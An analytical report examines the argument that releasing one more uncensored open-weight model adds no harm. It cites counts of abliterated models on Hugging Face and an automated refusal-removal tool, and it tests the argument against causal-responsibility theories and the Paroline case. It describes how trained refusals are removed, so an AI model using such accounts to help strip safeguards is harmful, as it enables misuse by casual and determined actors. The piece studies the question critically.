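# Does one more uncensored AI model make a difference? The argument that a release adds nothing because many already exist

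## The argument and the releases it defends

The negligible-difference defence holds that releasing one more uncensored AI model does no harm, because thousands are already free to download and anyone bent on misuse would simply take another. It can be used by people who release language models from which they, or somebody before them, have removed the trained refusals. A dealer who sells to a doubtful customer may similarly say that the shop next door would have sold him the same thing. Whether the defence succeeds depends partly on how many of these models there are and how people choose among them, and partly on the philosophical question of whether an act can be wrong when everything would have gone just as badly without it.

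### Open weights, refusals and uncensored models

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Huo Jingnan's NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The developer of an open-weight model posts these numbers publicly, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek release models this way. The best-known chatbots work differently. ChatGPT users, for example, send their requests to OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI can watch for abuse, patch the model or withdraw it.

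A developer who posts the weights gives up that control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart: more people get access, they can customise the model more deeply, they can run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that nobody can roll back all existing copies or ensure that each receives a safety update. The defence depends on this permanence, because if old models could be recalled, the thousands that exist today might not be available to a misuser next year.

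Developers train most of their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a bomb. Clever phrasing still gets some harmful requests through, and users complain that the models also refuse innocent ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs of the altered models and the people who post them, distinguishes refusals trained into the weights from filters that a company runs around the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that downloaders can easily switch off the filters. They can also alter the weights.

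An uncensored model is a version of an open-weight model that someone has changed to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The developer's own release, with its refusals intact, is the base model. The best-known way to make an uncensored model is abliteration, a family of methods that edit the model's parameters directly so that it seldom refuses. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. On average, 69% of the uncensored models' replies contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% of the ordinary models' replies. Uncensored models therefore refuse much less often than ordinary ones but still refuse some requests, and two of them may behave differently.

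Many uncensored models are released a second time as repackaged copies. Someone takes a model whose refusals have already been removed, converts it to run on ordinary hardware, usually by compressing it, and posts the result under another account. For the purposes of this defence, a publisher is anyone who makes an uncensored model publicly available, whether they removed the refusals or only repackaged the model. The defence looks most natural when a repackager makes it, because someone else has, by definition, already posted the model.

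### How many there are

Nearly all the measurements concern Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can post a model for others to download. In the most detailed one, 10a Labs searched the platform by keyword, in English, Chinese and Japanese, for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidate repositories, each a posted package of files with its own page. They then used a language model, GPT-5, to filter out false hits, which removed about 30% and left 12,360.

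Only 3,471 of these 12,360 were originals, meaning models whose refusals had been removed for the first time. Another 8,164 were repackaged copies, 547 were blends of an uncensored model with other models, and 178 were datasets. The total therefore overstates the number of separately made models more than threefold. Even 3,471 may overstate the variety, because several people can uncensor the same base model and each version is counted separately. The search also missed some models because it did not cover private repositories, other hosting platforms or direct downloads. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown. The claim that "thousands already exist" is still true if only originals are counted.

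The supply is also growing fast. Over the first 22 months of the period, publishers posted about 89 originals a month. In November 2025 people began using an automated tool that made the work possible without expertise, and over the next four and a half months the rate was about 338 a month. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the whole rise, but the details suggest that it did. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. That leaves about 106 made by other means, slightly more than the old monthly average, so the tool seems to have added to the older production without displacing it.

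The number of accounts that had produced at least one original also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Of all producers, 61% had published only one uncensored model. The defence seems made for people like these, who add one model to a stock of thousands and may never add another.

Other counts give different totals. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models in data up to 1 July 2025, nearly as many as 10a Labs found eight months later, after a boom in production. This is partly because their earliest models date from March 2022, nearly two years before the 10a Labs period opens. It is also partly because about three quarters of their total were compressed copies, and they identified only 548 models as the product of abliteration. The main conceptual difference is that Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. Their list includes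 Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released with no moderation built in, and the older GPT-Neo family. These models are not uncensored in the sense defined above, because nobody removed refusals from them.

This affects how the study's download figures should be read. Mistral-7B-v0.1 accounts for nearly 20 million downloads, more than any other model in the study, and GPT-Neo models are also among the ten most downloaded. These figures show how popular certain developers' releases were, but they are much weaker evidence of demand for stripped models.

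Journalists have mostly relied on Hugging Face's own listings. According to the NPR report on WYSU, the platform listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July, a figure that includes models tagged as uncensored under other names. These tallies depend on the labels publishers choose, so they miss models described in other ways, and they presumably count repackaged copies along with originals. The tenfold rise is therefore better evidence than either of the totals it compares, though it may partly reflect the word "abliterated" becoming more common. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an academic survey by B. A. Sokhansanj, worked from 8,608 repositories, more than the journalists' totals but fewer than those of the two larger studies.

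Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the automated tool, makes the largest claim about use. He told the Financial Times, in a report that also ran as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. Both figures are his own. The monthly rates in the 10a Labs survey suggest that people had made something over 800 originals with the tool by early March 2026. Weidmann gave his total at least some weeks later, so it must reflect rapid further growth, a broader way of counting, or both. The downloads average about 3,700 per model, but there may be fewer users than downloads because one person may download the same file many times, and some users may not misuse the models.

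None of these figures measures misuse. People run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they do, and the public evidence of harmful use is largely anecdotal. The NPR report cites one case from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, in which someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to attack a building. People who defend a release can accept that such things happen and still argue that this person would have had thousands of other models to turn to.

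### The defence in premises

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Models equivalent to this one are already available.
2. Whoever would misuse this one would, in its absence, misuse another.
3. So misuse is no greater than it would have been without the release.
4. An act that makes no one worse off is not wrong on account of harm.

Therefore the release is not wrong on account of harm.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction, since none of the publishers quoted above states it in full. The closest published version is about a method rather than a model. When Andrew Arditi and his colleagues presented the research behind abliteration in 2024, they wrote, "We do not believe this introduces any new risks", reasoning that people already knew how cheaply safety training could be undone. This goes from the first premise to the third, but for techniques: an equivalent way of removing refusals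 existed, so a new one added no risk. They did not need to discuss whether people would switch between finished models. Later history complicates their case somewhat, because a method that adds nothing for experts may still be the one that somebody automates for everyone else. Arditi told Stokel-Walker in 2026 that he felt "a bit torn" in the debate over uncensored models.

In the same article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but replies that offering the finished models to everyone on a mass scale is different. The first premise therefore has to say "available", because a model that a skilled person could make in an afternoon is not yet available to an unskilled one. The defence as given here relies on models that are already posted and ready to run.

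Whether the first premise is true also depends on when a model is released. It was false for the first uncensored model, and it is false again for a short while whenever a developer releases a base model more capable than its predecessors and no uncensored version of it exists yet. Each release after that makes the premise a little truer for the next publisher. This is odd, because if every publisher since the early ones could use this defence, then together they built the large supply that excuses each of them, through releases that each supposedly made no difference.

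The second premise is about what people would do, so counting models cannot establish it. It depends on a high replacement rate, the share of a model's misusers who would have done the same with another model if this one had not existed. Taken literally, the premise requires a rate of 100%. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a model and that 950 of them would otherwise have used a different one to the same effect. The other 50 account for the added misuse, meaning misuse that would not have happened without the release, and a publisher who claims the release makes no difference is ignoring them. The publisher could instead claim only that the difference is small. But then the third premise becomes "misuse is hardly any greater", the fourth no longer applies as it stands, and the publisher needs a further principle that small amounts of harm do not count.

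The third premise compares misuse after a release with the misuse that would have occurred if the publisher had held back, and both sides can misread it. A critic who finds a fraud ring running on a particular model has shown that the model was misused, which the defence allows, but the ring might have run on something else without that release. A defender who cites the 12,360 repositories hasn't made the comparison either. The comparison must also include misuse of what other people make from the release, since repackagers copy the original and others blend it into new models.

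The fourth premise is the only purely moral one, and it is narrow. It covers only wrongness on account of harm, where harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Other objections to a release remain open. For example, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and a publisher can break that rule no matter how many others did so first. Someone might also hold that supplying a wrongdoer makes one complicit even if the wrongdoer had other suppliers. The conclusion is limited in the same way, so it does not imply that the release is permissible all things considered, let alone good.

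### Three claims that resemble it

Publishers and commentators often run the defence together with other arguments, some of which are better and some worse.

One of these is that if this publisher holds back, somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This claim is a forecast, whereas the defence as stated relies on models that already exist. For well-known base models it is a good forecast. Weidmann says he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and so many people are equipped to do the same that a rival version would surely have followed soon. The first publisher of a given model has to rely on the forecast, because nothing equivalent is available yet. But the forecast, unlike the defence, implies that the publisher gets the model to people sooner. That may matter very little, depending on how long the interval is and what people do in it,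 but it can't be assumed to make no difference.

Another claim is that the information is already on the web. This compares the uncensored model with a search engine or a textbook, so it depends on whether the model gives a misuser anything those sources do not. It may sometimes give encouragement, which a textbook does not. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that the encouragement worried him more than the information, and he described abliterated models calling a plan to build a bomb a great idea. This weakens the claim about the web but not the negligible-difference defence, because other uncensored models may be just as encouraging. The two arguments are easy to confuse, partly because official risk assessment combines them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes marginal risk, the risk a release adds, as relative to both existing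 models and other technologies.

A separate argument is that models are mere tools and that responsibility for misuse lies with the user. This argument doesn't depend on whether similar models already exist. If it is right, it excuses the first uncensored model as fully as the ten-thousandth, and would also excuse a release that demonstrably increased crime. The argument that a release adds nothing may still succeed even if this one is wrong.

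Weidmann defends uncensored models on grounds other than the claim that one more makes little difference. He told NPR that AI processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use follows from models being tools. His other reasons are political. He thinks that a very small set of companies decides what models may say, which produces a stifling intellectual climate, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever." Publishers with a commercial interest give different reasons. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the co-founder of a paid service for such models wants to let those who defend computer systems "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do.

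These are arguments that publication does some good, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it changes nothing. If one more model makes no difference to criminals because they already have thousands of others, those thousands would also seem to serve researchers and citizens who want unfiltered answers. A publisher can resolve this by showing that legitimate users care about features that don't matter to misusers, such as fluency in a smaller language. That may be true in particular cases, but anyone who makes both claims needs to show why existing models are adequate substitutes for misusers but not for legitimate users.

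Accepting the first premise also doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, the AI security company that tested altered models with the Financial Times, told the newspaper that "the genie is out of the bottle." He inferred that society needs to prepare. Someone can believe that the models are out for good and still think it wrong to add to them.

The premises need different kinds of test. The step from available substitutes to unchanged misuse assumes that a cause contributes nothing when another would have had the same effect, so the report first examines the kinds of causal redundancy and what each implies about responsibility. Whether the existing models are equivalent (premise 1) and whether misusers would switch to them (premise 2) depin turn on how far one uncensored model can replace another. The claim that misuse stays the same (premise 3) faces two further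 difficulties. An extra copy may make uncensored models easier to find and harder to remove, and a release that very probably changes nothing may carry a small chance of changing a great deal. The principle that harm does not make an act wrong if the act leaves no one worse off (premise 4) is a moral claim, which would need defending even if every fact favoured the publisher. Governments and AI companies use close variants of the first three premises when they judge open-weight releases by marginal risk, so the reasoning can also be tested in their practice, beyond the people who publish uncensored models.

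## What kind of causal redundancy is involved

A publisher who says that misuse would have happened anyway is claiming that the release is a redundant cause. Philosophers usually call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and the outcome would still occur if any one of them were absent. The term accurately describes only some of an uncensored model's effects. This section assumes for now that the existing models are equivalent and that the replacement rate is 100%, so that every misuser would switch. These assumptions separate the causal question from the factual ones.

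### Tom's load of waste

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, imagine a man called Robinson who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into the water, the lake rises over the island, and Robinson drowns. Tom is one of the 51, and his load alone would have done nothing. The two philosophers tell the story in three versions:

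- **Robinson I:** Tom's load is necessary. If he had kept it out of the lake, Robinson would have lived.
- **Robinson II:** The other 50 loads are enough to flood the island, so Robinson would have drowned whatever Tom did.
- **Robinson III:** Tom shovels his waste in after the island has flooded and Robinson is already dead.

They call Tom an overdeterminer only in Robinson II. In Robinson III, nothing connects his load to the death, and they find it hard to see why he should not dump it, unless dumping is objectionable for some other reason, such as disrespect.

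A late publisher is in Tom's position in Robinson III only with respect to outcomes that had already occurred. Thousands of models were online before this one, so its release did not make uncensored models obtainable or cause any earlier misuse. But Robinson can drown only once, whereas misuse continues. Someone who will want help with a fraud next spring has not yet chosen a model, and may pick one released today.

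If the outcome is instead that uncensored models *remain* obtainable, the release resembles Robinson II. Suppose 20 equivalent copies of a model are online. Any one of them would keep the model obtainable and no particular one is needed, so its continued availability is overdetermined in the strict sense. The latest copy contributes as much as the earliest, because what people can download next year depends on what is still posted then, not on who posted first. Robinson I fits the rarer case where someone publishes an uncensored version of a new base model that has no equivalent yet.

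### One incident, one model

A particular misuse has a different structure. The fraudster downloads one model and sends his victims the messages it writes, while the other 19 copies play no part. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it if the first had not.

In Barry and Øverland's example, Al and Jonathan each start a fire to burn down Martin's house, and Al's fire reaches it first. The house would have burned down without Al's fire, but his fire is the one that destroyed it. Whether either man counts as redundant depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. Neither fire was necessary for the house to burn down, but only Al's was involved in this particular burning. Similarly, "somebody commits fraud with an uncensored model" may be overdetermined while "this fraud, with these messages, from this model" is not.

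The same analysis applies to the lake. Suppose that 40 loads are enough to flood the island. If the 51 neighbours empty their shovels one after another, the first 40 drown Robinson and the last 11 contribute nothing. If they all do it at the same moment and from the same distance, each contributes 40/51 (about 78%) of his load. Barry and Øverland suspect that in a world like ours no outcome is overdetermined when it is described in enough detail.

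Uncensored models rarely combine the way the waste does. A fraudster who uses one of 20 copies gets all his text from that copy. Models do combine when one is made from another, because misuse of a repackaged copy also depends on the original. The two publishers contributed successive steps to the same misuse, so neither can claim that the other was a backup that would have enabled it anyway.

In any given incident, the publisher of the model that was used is in Al's position, and the publishers of the unused copies are in Jonathan's. "It would have happened anyway" is also true of Al, but few people would think that it clears him, which suggests that the defence needs more than the existence of backups.

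A publisher differs greatly from Al, however, because Al burned the house himself, whereas a publisher releases a model that someone else misuses. Barry and Øverland limit their argument to people who *do* harm, which typically takes an action by the agent and an unbroken causal process from it to the injury, as when Sue drives her car into John and breaks his leg. They set aside conduct that merely enables harm. A phone call that distracts Al and delays his fire affects how the house burns, but the caller has not burned it down. A publisher is an enabler in this sense, because he supplies the model and the misuser decides what to do with it.

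Most people think the reasons against enabling harm are weaker than the reasons against doing it, so conclusions drawn from Tom and Al apply to publishers with less force. How much less is disputable, and presumably depends on what the publisher can foresee and how suited the thing supplied is to harmful use. The conclusions should still have some force. A man who lends his car to a friend who has said he will use it to run somebody over has done something wrong, even though the friend does the driving. The friend's access to other cars is a separate consideration from the friend's free choice, so a publisher who relies on the misuser's choice has switched to the argument that models are mere tools.

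### Four ways of counting a cause

The but-for test counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Removing any one of the 20 copies leaves the model obtainable, so the test implies that none of the 20 publishers caused it to be obtainable, even though each of them published a copy.

The but-for test also fails in cases of pre-emption. In an example from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause, even though her rock is the one that hit. Likewise, a publisher who shows that a fraud would have happened without his model has not shown that the model played no part in it.

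In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test as an improvement. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Tom is not needed among all 51 shovellers, but he is needed in any group of 40 that includes him, because 40 loads are just enough to flood the island. So Tom is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is every other shoveller. Each of the 20 copies is also a cause, since it forms a sufficient set by itself.

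Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, gives a reason for dividing the whole this way. Her example is Charles, who likes long drives in an old and wasteful car. If all the world's drivers are treated as a single set, no one driver is necessary for the effect, so no one's driving is part of the cause, and climate change would have no causes. Because that is absurd, she divides the drivers into smaller sets, each just large enough to produce the effect, so that Charles's set would be too small without him. She acknowledges that Charles can accept that he is part of the cause and still ask why that gives him a reason to stay at home, given that the climate will be the same either way.

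Barry and Øverland think that the NESS test counts too many people as contributors. Suppose that Bill and Ben throw rocks at a shop window. Bill's rock breaks the glass, and Ben's passes through the hole without touching anything. Barry and Øverland class Ben's throw as a NESS condition because it was sufficient for a broken window, yet it contributed nothing. A supporter of the test could reply that Ben's throw was not sufficient, because a rock can break a window only if the glass is still there when it arrives. This seems right to me, but it makes the test depend again on which process actually ran to completion.

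That question matters for publishers because a loose reading of the test would make the owner of every unused copy a contributor to every fraud, even if nobody has ever downloaded that copy.

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern treat responsibility as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, and a cause has a degree of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the act decisive. In their standard example, 11 people vote in an election. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

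With 20 copies, the other 19 would have to disappear before one became decisive, so k is 19 and each publisher's degree is 1/20. In Tom's case, 50 other people shovel, and he would become decisive if only 39 did. That takes 11 changes, so his degree is 1/12.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, considers every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time. In each order, the participant whose arrival produces the outcome gets all the credit. A participant's share is the proportion of orders in which his arrival produces the outcome. With 20 copies that are each sufficient, the first to arrive always produces it, and each copy comes first in 1/20 of the orders. With the lake, the fortieth load produces it, and Tom's load comes fortieth in 1/51 of the orders.

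| Test | One of 20 copies, each sufficient | Tom among 51, when 40 suffice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for | 0 | 0 |
| NESS | a cause | a cause |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/20 | 1/12 |
| Shapley | 1/20 | 1/51 |

The agreement on 1/20 is something of a coincidence, because Shapley shares always add up to one outcome and Chockler–Halpern degrees need not. For the 51 shovellers, the degrees add up to 4.25. The gap is widest when all 51 loads are necessary, since Tom's degree is then 1 and his Shapley share is still 1/51. Barry and Øverland side with the higher figure in that case. If everybody knows that all 51 loads are needed, they doubt that any one shoveller is less to blame than somebody who drowned Robinson alone, because each could have saved him by stopping.

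These figures concern the general fact that the model is obtainable. For a single fraud that used one of the 20 copies, the publishers of the other 19 have a degree of responsibility of 0, as Billy does. The degree for the publisher of the copy that was used depends on which hypothetical changes are allowed. If we can hold fixed that the other copies went unused, his release is decisive and his degree is 1. But then we have to imagine that a fraudster who is ready to switch finds his first choice missing and still doesn't switch. Chockler and Halpern call the equivalent assumption, that Billy's perfect throw would miss, "somewhat unreasonable", and without it Suzy's degree falls from 1 to 1/2. The publisher's degree falls to 1/20 if the only change allowed is deleting rival copies. If we can also change the fraudster's willingness to look elsewhere, it falls only to 1/2, because that one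 change would make the release decisive.

So the same facts yield 1, 1/2 or 1/20, depending on how we model the situation. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts this dependence and considers it a merit, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. But it also means that the formula alone can't settle how responsible a publisher is.

### What a share of causation can settle

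A share of responsibility can help divide a bill once people have agreed that somebody should pay, and it can separate large contributors from small ones. It is a poor guide to whether an act was wrong, and Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as one. They say their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which moral judgement seems to need.

Dilution is the clearest problem. When somebody posts a twenty-first copy, the share of each of the first 20 publishers drops from 1/20 to 1/21, though no victim is better off. If the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found were all equivalent, each publisher's share would be below 0.03%. If wrongness shrank in proportion, publishers could reduce one another's guilt by publishing more. Similarly, if two gunmen shoot a man at the same instant, each with a fatal bullet, the Chockler–Halpern degree and the Shapley value both give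 each gunman 1/2, even though each is fully guilty of murder.

Someone with a score of zero can still be responsible for the outcome. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a chemical plant where a leak will lead to an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same time. Each independently decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Either could say that pressing his own button would have been useless, since the other man didn't press his. Sartorio argues that neither worker caused the explosion but both are responsible for it. Otherwise each man's wrong would excuse the other's, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly. She contrasts this with a version in which the second button is automatic and jams, where the lone worker is responsible for not trying but not for the explosion.

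Publishers who cite one another's releases look more like the two readers than like the man with the jammed button, because their backups are other people's choices. But the two readers act at the same moment and without knowing about each other, while a late publisher can see that other models are already available and that he cannot undo this. Some earlier publishers may also have done nothing wrong, for instance if they released a model for research when misuse was hard to foresee. Sartorio's case shows that "the others made mine redundant" is not a general excuse, but it does not show that every redundant contributor is guilty.

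She also gives an example that favours some publishers. If a sniper and I both fire at my enemy and only the sniper's bullet reaches him, I am responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death. By the same reasoning, someone whose uncensored model played no part in a fraud is not responsible for that fraud, even if posting the model was wrong.

### The chance of belonging to the actual cause

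The analysis so far starts from a harm that has already occurred, but a publisher has to decide beforehand, without knowing who will use the file. Chockler and Halpern account for this uncertainty by defining blame as an agent's expected degree of responsibility, given what he knows or ought to know. In a firing squad of ten where one unidentified rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a fraudster is equally likely to pick any of 20 copies, each publisher's blame for the fraud is 1/20 multiplied by the degree of responsibility that the publisher of the chosen copy would bear. The result is 1/20, 1/40 or 1/400, depending on which of the three figures for responsibility one accepts.

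Barry and Øverland's own proposal also uses probability, but it doesn't divide by the number of backups. They suggest that the reason against acting is stronger the worse the outcome is and the more likely the agent is to belong to the set of conditions that actually produces it. If 51 people shovel, Tom's chance of belonging to that set is 40/51 when 40 loads suffice and 1/51 when one load does. If he has no chance of belonging to it, this reason disappears, though the act may be wrong for some other reason. Shelly Kagan's argument from expected harm relies instead on the probability of making a difference. In Robinson II, Tom knows that he will make no difference, but he still has a high chance of being one of the people who drown Robinson.

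Suppose we apply the proposal to publishing and set aside for now that publishers only enable harm. It then distinguishes between releases that the defence treats alike. A file that nobody downloads has no chance of being used in a fraud, so the proposal gives its publisher no reason against posting it. The publisher can't be certain in advance that nobody will download it, but somebody who posts yet another compressed copy of an outdated model may have good grounds to expect few downloads.

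A popular release is more likely to be used in a serious misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that one download in 10,000 leads to a serious misuse and that downloads are independent. A model with 3,700 downloads, about the average implied by Weidmann's figures, then has a 31% chance of being used in at least one. With 50,000 downloads, the chance is over 99%. Having more rival copies lowers these chances only by drawing downloads away. A publisher who promotes a model, gives it a recognisable name and makes it easy to run therefore strengthens the reason against releasing it, even if every user would otherwise have used another model.

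A defender of the release will ask why it matters whose file the fraudster used if the victim loses the same money. This sceptic holds that the morality of an act depends only on the difference it makes. Barry and Øverland point to a difficulty for that view, though they do not claim to refute it. If somebody could still save Robinson by imposing a heavy burden on the people with shovels, it seems fair to impose more on them than on a bystander who had never touched the lake. The sceptic must either deny this or explain why people who, on this view, had no duty to hold back should bear the extra burden.

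They also concede that it is worse to expose somebody to a 1/51 risk of death than to be one of 51 people shooting at him when a single bullet will kill him, even though the chance of killing him is 1/51 in both cases. Because the harm is certain in the second case, the reason against joining in is weaker, and the good achieved by joining in can more easily outweigh it. Tom may dump his waste if that is the only way to save another person from drowning, but not to help Alice tidy her garden, even if 15 loads would flood the island and the chance that his load is among them is only 15/51, or about 29%.

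A publisher's justification would have to be more like the rescue than the gardening, though enabling harm requires less justification than doing it. Giving security researchers a tool they lack might be enough, but a higher place in a list of popular downloads would not. If the proposal is right, even a publisher whose release changes nothing needs a justification of this kind, and the negligible-difference defence doesn't provide one.

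### A court divides an overdetermined loss

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a real case of this structure in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). The victim, called Amy in the proceedings, was eight and nine years old when her uncle abused her to produce images. She seemed to have recovered until, at 17, she learned that people were trading the images online. In 2009, Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 images of child abuse, two of which showed Amy. A federal statute required courts to make such offenders pay the victim's losses, and Amy sought nearly $3.4 million from him, with almost $3 million for lost income and about $500,000 for treatment.

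Thousands of other people had the same images. Amy had never heard of Paroline, and both sides agreed that none of her losses came from knowing about him. The trial court awarded nothing, because the government could not prove what losses she would have avoided without his offence. The appeal court instead held each possessor liable for all her losses.

The Supreme Court rejected both answers. Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that nobody could satisfy the but-for test, but thought it would be perverse to turn a victim away because so many people had wronged her. He noted that tort law has other tests for such cases. Under these tests, if three people lean on a car and roll it off a cliff when any two would have been enough, each counts as a cause. Kennedy called the tests a kind of legal fiction and refused to extend them so far that one man would have to pay for the acts of thousands.

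Paroline instead owed an amount that matched his "relative role in the causal process" and was neither severe nor token. Kennedy declined to give a formula but listed factors that trial judges might weigh, such as how many offenders there were, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on or helped to produce them. Four justices joined his opinion, and the Court sent the case back for further proceedings (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *No. 12-8561*).

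Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with Justices Scalia and Thomas, agreed that Amy deserved payment but found that the statute required proof of the loss this defendant had caused, and that such proof was impossible. He argued that any figure would be arbitrary, since lower courts that awarded her less than her full losses had ordered sums from $50 to $530,000. He added that a true proportional share would be pitiful, citing an estimate of one part in 71,000, or $47. In a separate dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the full amount, payable in instalments if necessary. Tort law imposes the same liability when several people intentionally cause a harm that cannot be divided. In 2018, the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act kept the relative-role standard and set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant.

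The case shows that a legal system can hold someone accountable for a redundant contribution without pretending it made a measurable difference. The straightforward calculation gave a share of $47, but Kennedy's ban on trivial awards and the later minimum both overrode it.

The case is a weak precedent for judging publishers, though. Paroline had already pleaded guilty, so the Court had to decide only what he owed, whereas the dispute about publishing a model is over whether it is wrong. His offence was also part of the injury, because Amy suffered from knowing that people were looking at her, and that harm didn't depend on what anyone else chose to do next. A publisher is closer to the distributors of the images, whom Kennedy thought more responsible than a possessor because one distributor may cause thousands of further viewings. Even that comparison is imperfect, because everyone who receives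 such an image commits an offence, while many people who download an uncensored model use it innocently.

The losses also differ in structure. Thousands of people together caused Amy's single loss, and nobody could trace a part of it to any one of them. Frauds committed with uncensored models are separate events with separate victims, and each involves a particular model, even if investigators never identify it. When they do identify it, the loss need not be divided among everyone who has posted a similar file.

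## Whether one uncensored model replaces another

The second premise of the defence is a prediction: people who would misuse this model would, if it did not exist, misuse another to the same effect. The causal analysis assumed that all of them would. Without that assumption, the misuse that a release adds is

added misuse = U × s × (1 − r)

where U is the number of misuse incidents in a year with the release available, s is the share of those incidents that run on the release or on copies made from it, and r is the replacement rate. U × s gives the misuse that runs on the release, and multiplying by 1 − r leaves only the part that would not have happened without it.

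Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that there are 1,000 incidents a year, that 0.5% of them run on a particular release, and that 95% of its misusers would have switched. Five incidents a year then run on the release, but it adds only 0.25, or one every four years. The result is very sensitive to r:

| Replacement rate | Incidents a year that the release adds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
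| 99% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 0% | 5 |

A publisher who says that nearly everyone would switch to another model could mean 99% or 95%, but the release would add five times as much misuse if the figure is 95%.

Nobody has a good estimate of r. Estimating it would require knowing what misusers do when the model they wanted is missing, and the surveys of Hugging Face only count models and downloads. At best, we can ask how hard a misuser would look for a substitute and how well it would work for them.

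The values of s and r are also related. If many misusers choose a model because it is more capable or easier to run than its rivals, the same qualities make it harder to replace, so a large share tends to go with a lower replacement rate. The exception is a model that is popular only because it has a familiar name or appears first in a list, since its misusers might do equally well with another model.

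### Determined and casual misusers

A determined misuser will spend time on his goal. If one uncensored model is unavailable he tries another, and if none is available he may remove a model's refusals himself. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times, in the report that The Irish Times also ran, that this once took "a more informed and persistent actor" but is now much easier for the average person. The Financial Times reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. For a determined misuser, then, r should be close to 1 whenever a suitable base model is available, because the lack of a ready-made version hinders him very little.

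A casual misuser acts on curiosity, anger or a passing opportunity, and may give up at the first difficulty. For example, a teenager who wants to frighten a classmate may have heard of one model that will write the threats. If he can't find it, he may look for another or lose interest. The replacement rate for casual misusers is probably lower, though still well above zero. They can also turn to ordinary chatbots, whose refusals are unreliable. According to the NPR report, people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with the guardrails in place.

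The r in the formula is an average over determined and casual misusers, which can be misleading. Suppose determined misusers commit four of the five incidents in the example and have a replacement rate of 99%, while a casual misuser with a rate of 60% commits the other. The release then adds 0.04 incidents through the determined misusers and 0.4 through the casual one, who accounts for 20% of the incidents but about 90% of the added misuse. So a publisher who says serious criminals would have found another model may be right about them and still leave out most of the misuse his release adds.

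That calculation counts every incident equally, which understates the harm done by determined users. If each of their incidents did 20 times as much harm as a casual user's, they would account for two thirds of the added harm despite their high replacement rate.

The two groups also need different things from a substitute. Almost any uncensored model would serve the casual misuser, so whether he finds a replacement depends mostly on whether he bothers to look. The determined misuser will certainly look, but his high replacement rate depends on a comparable model being available, and there isn't one for some difficult tasks.

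### What a misuser loses by switching

The largest difference between uncensored models comes from the base model, because removing refusals does not give a weak model new abilities. The base model matters a great deal for breaking into software, but hardly at all for writing a threatening message or a simple scam e-mail.

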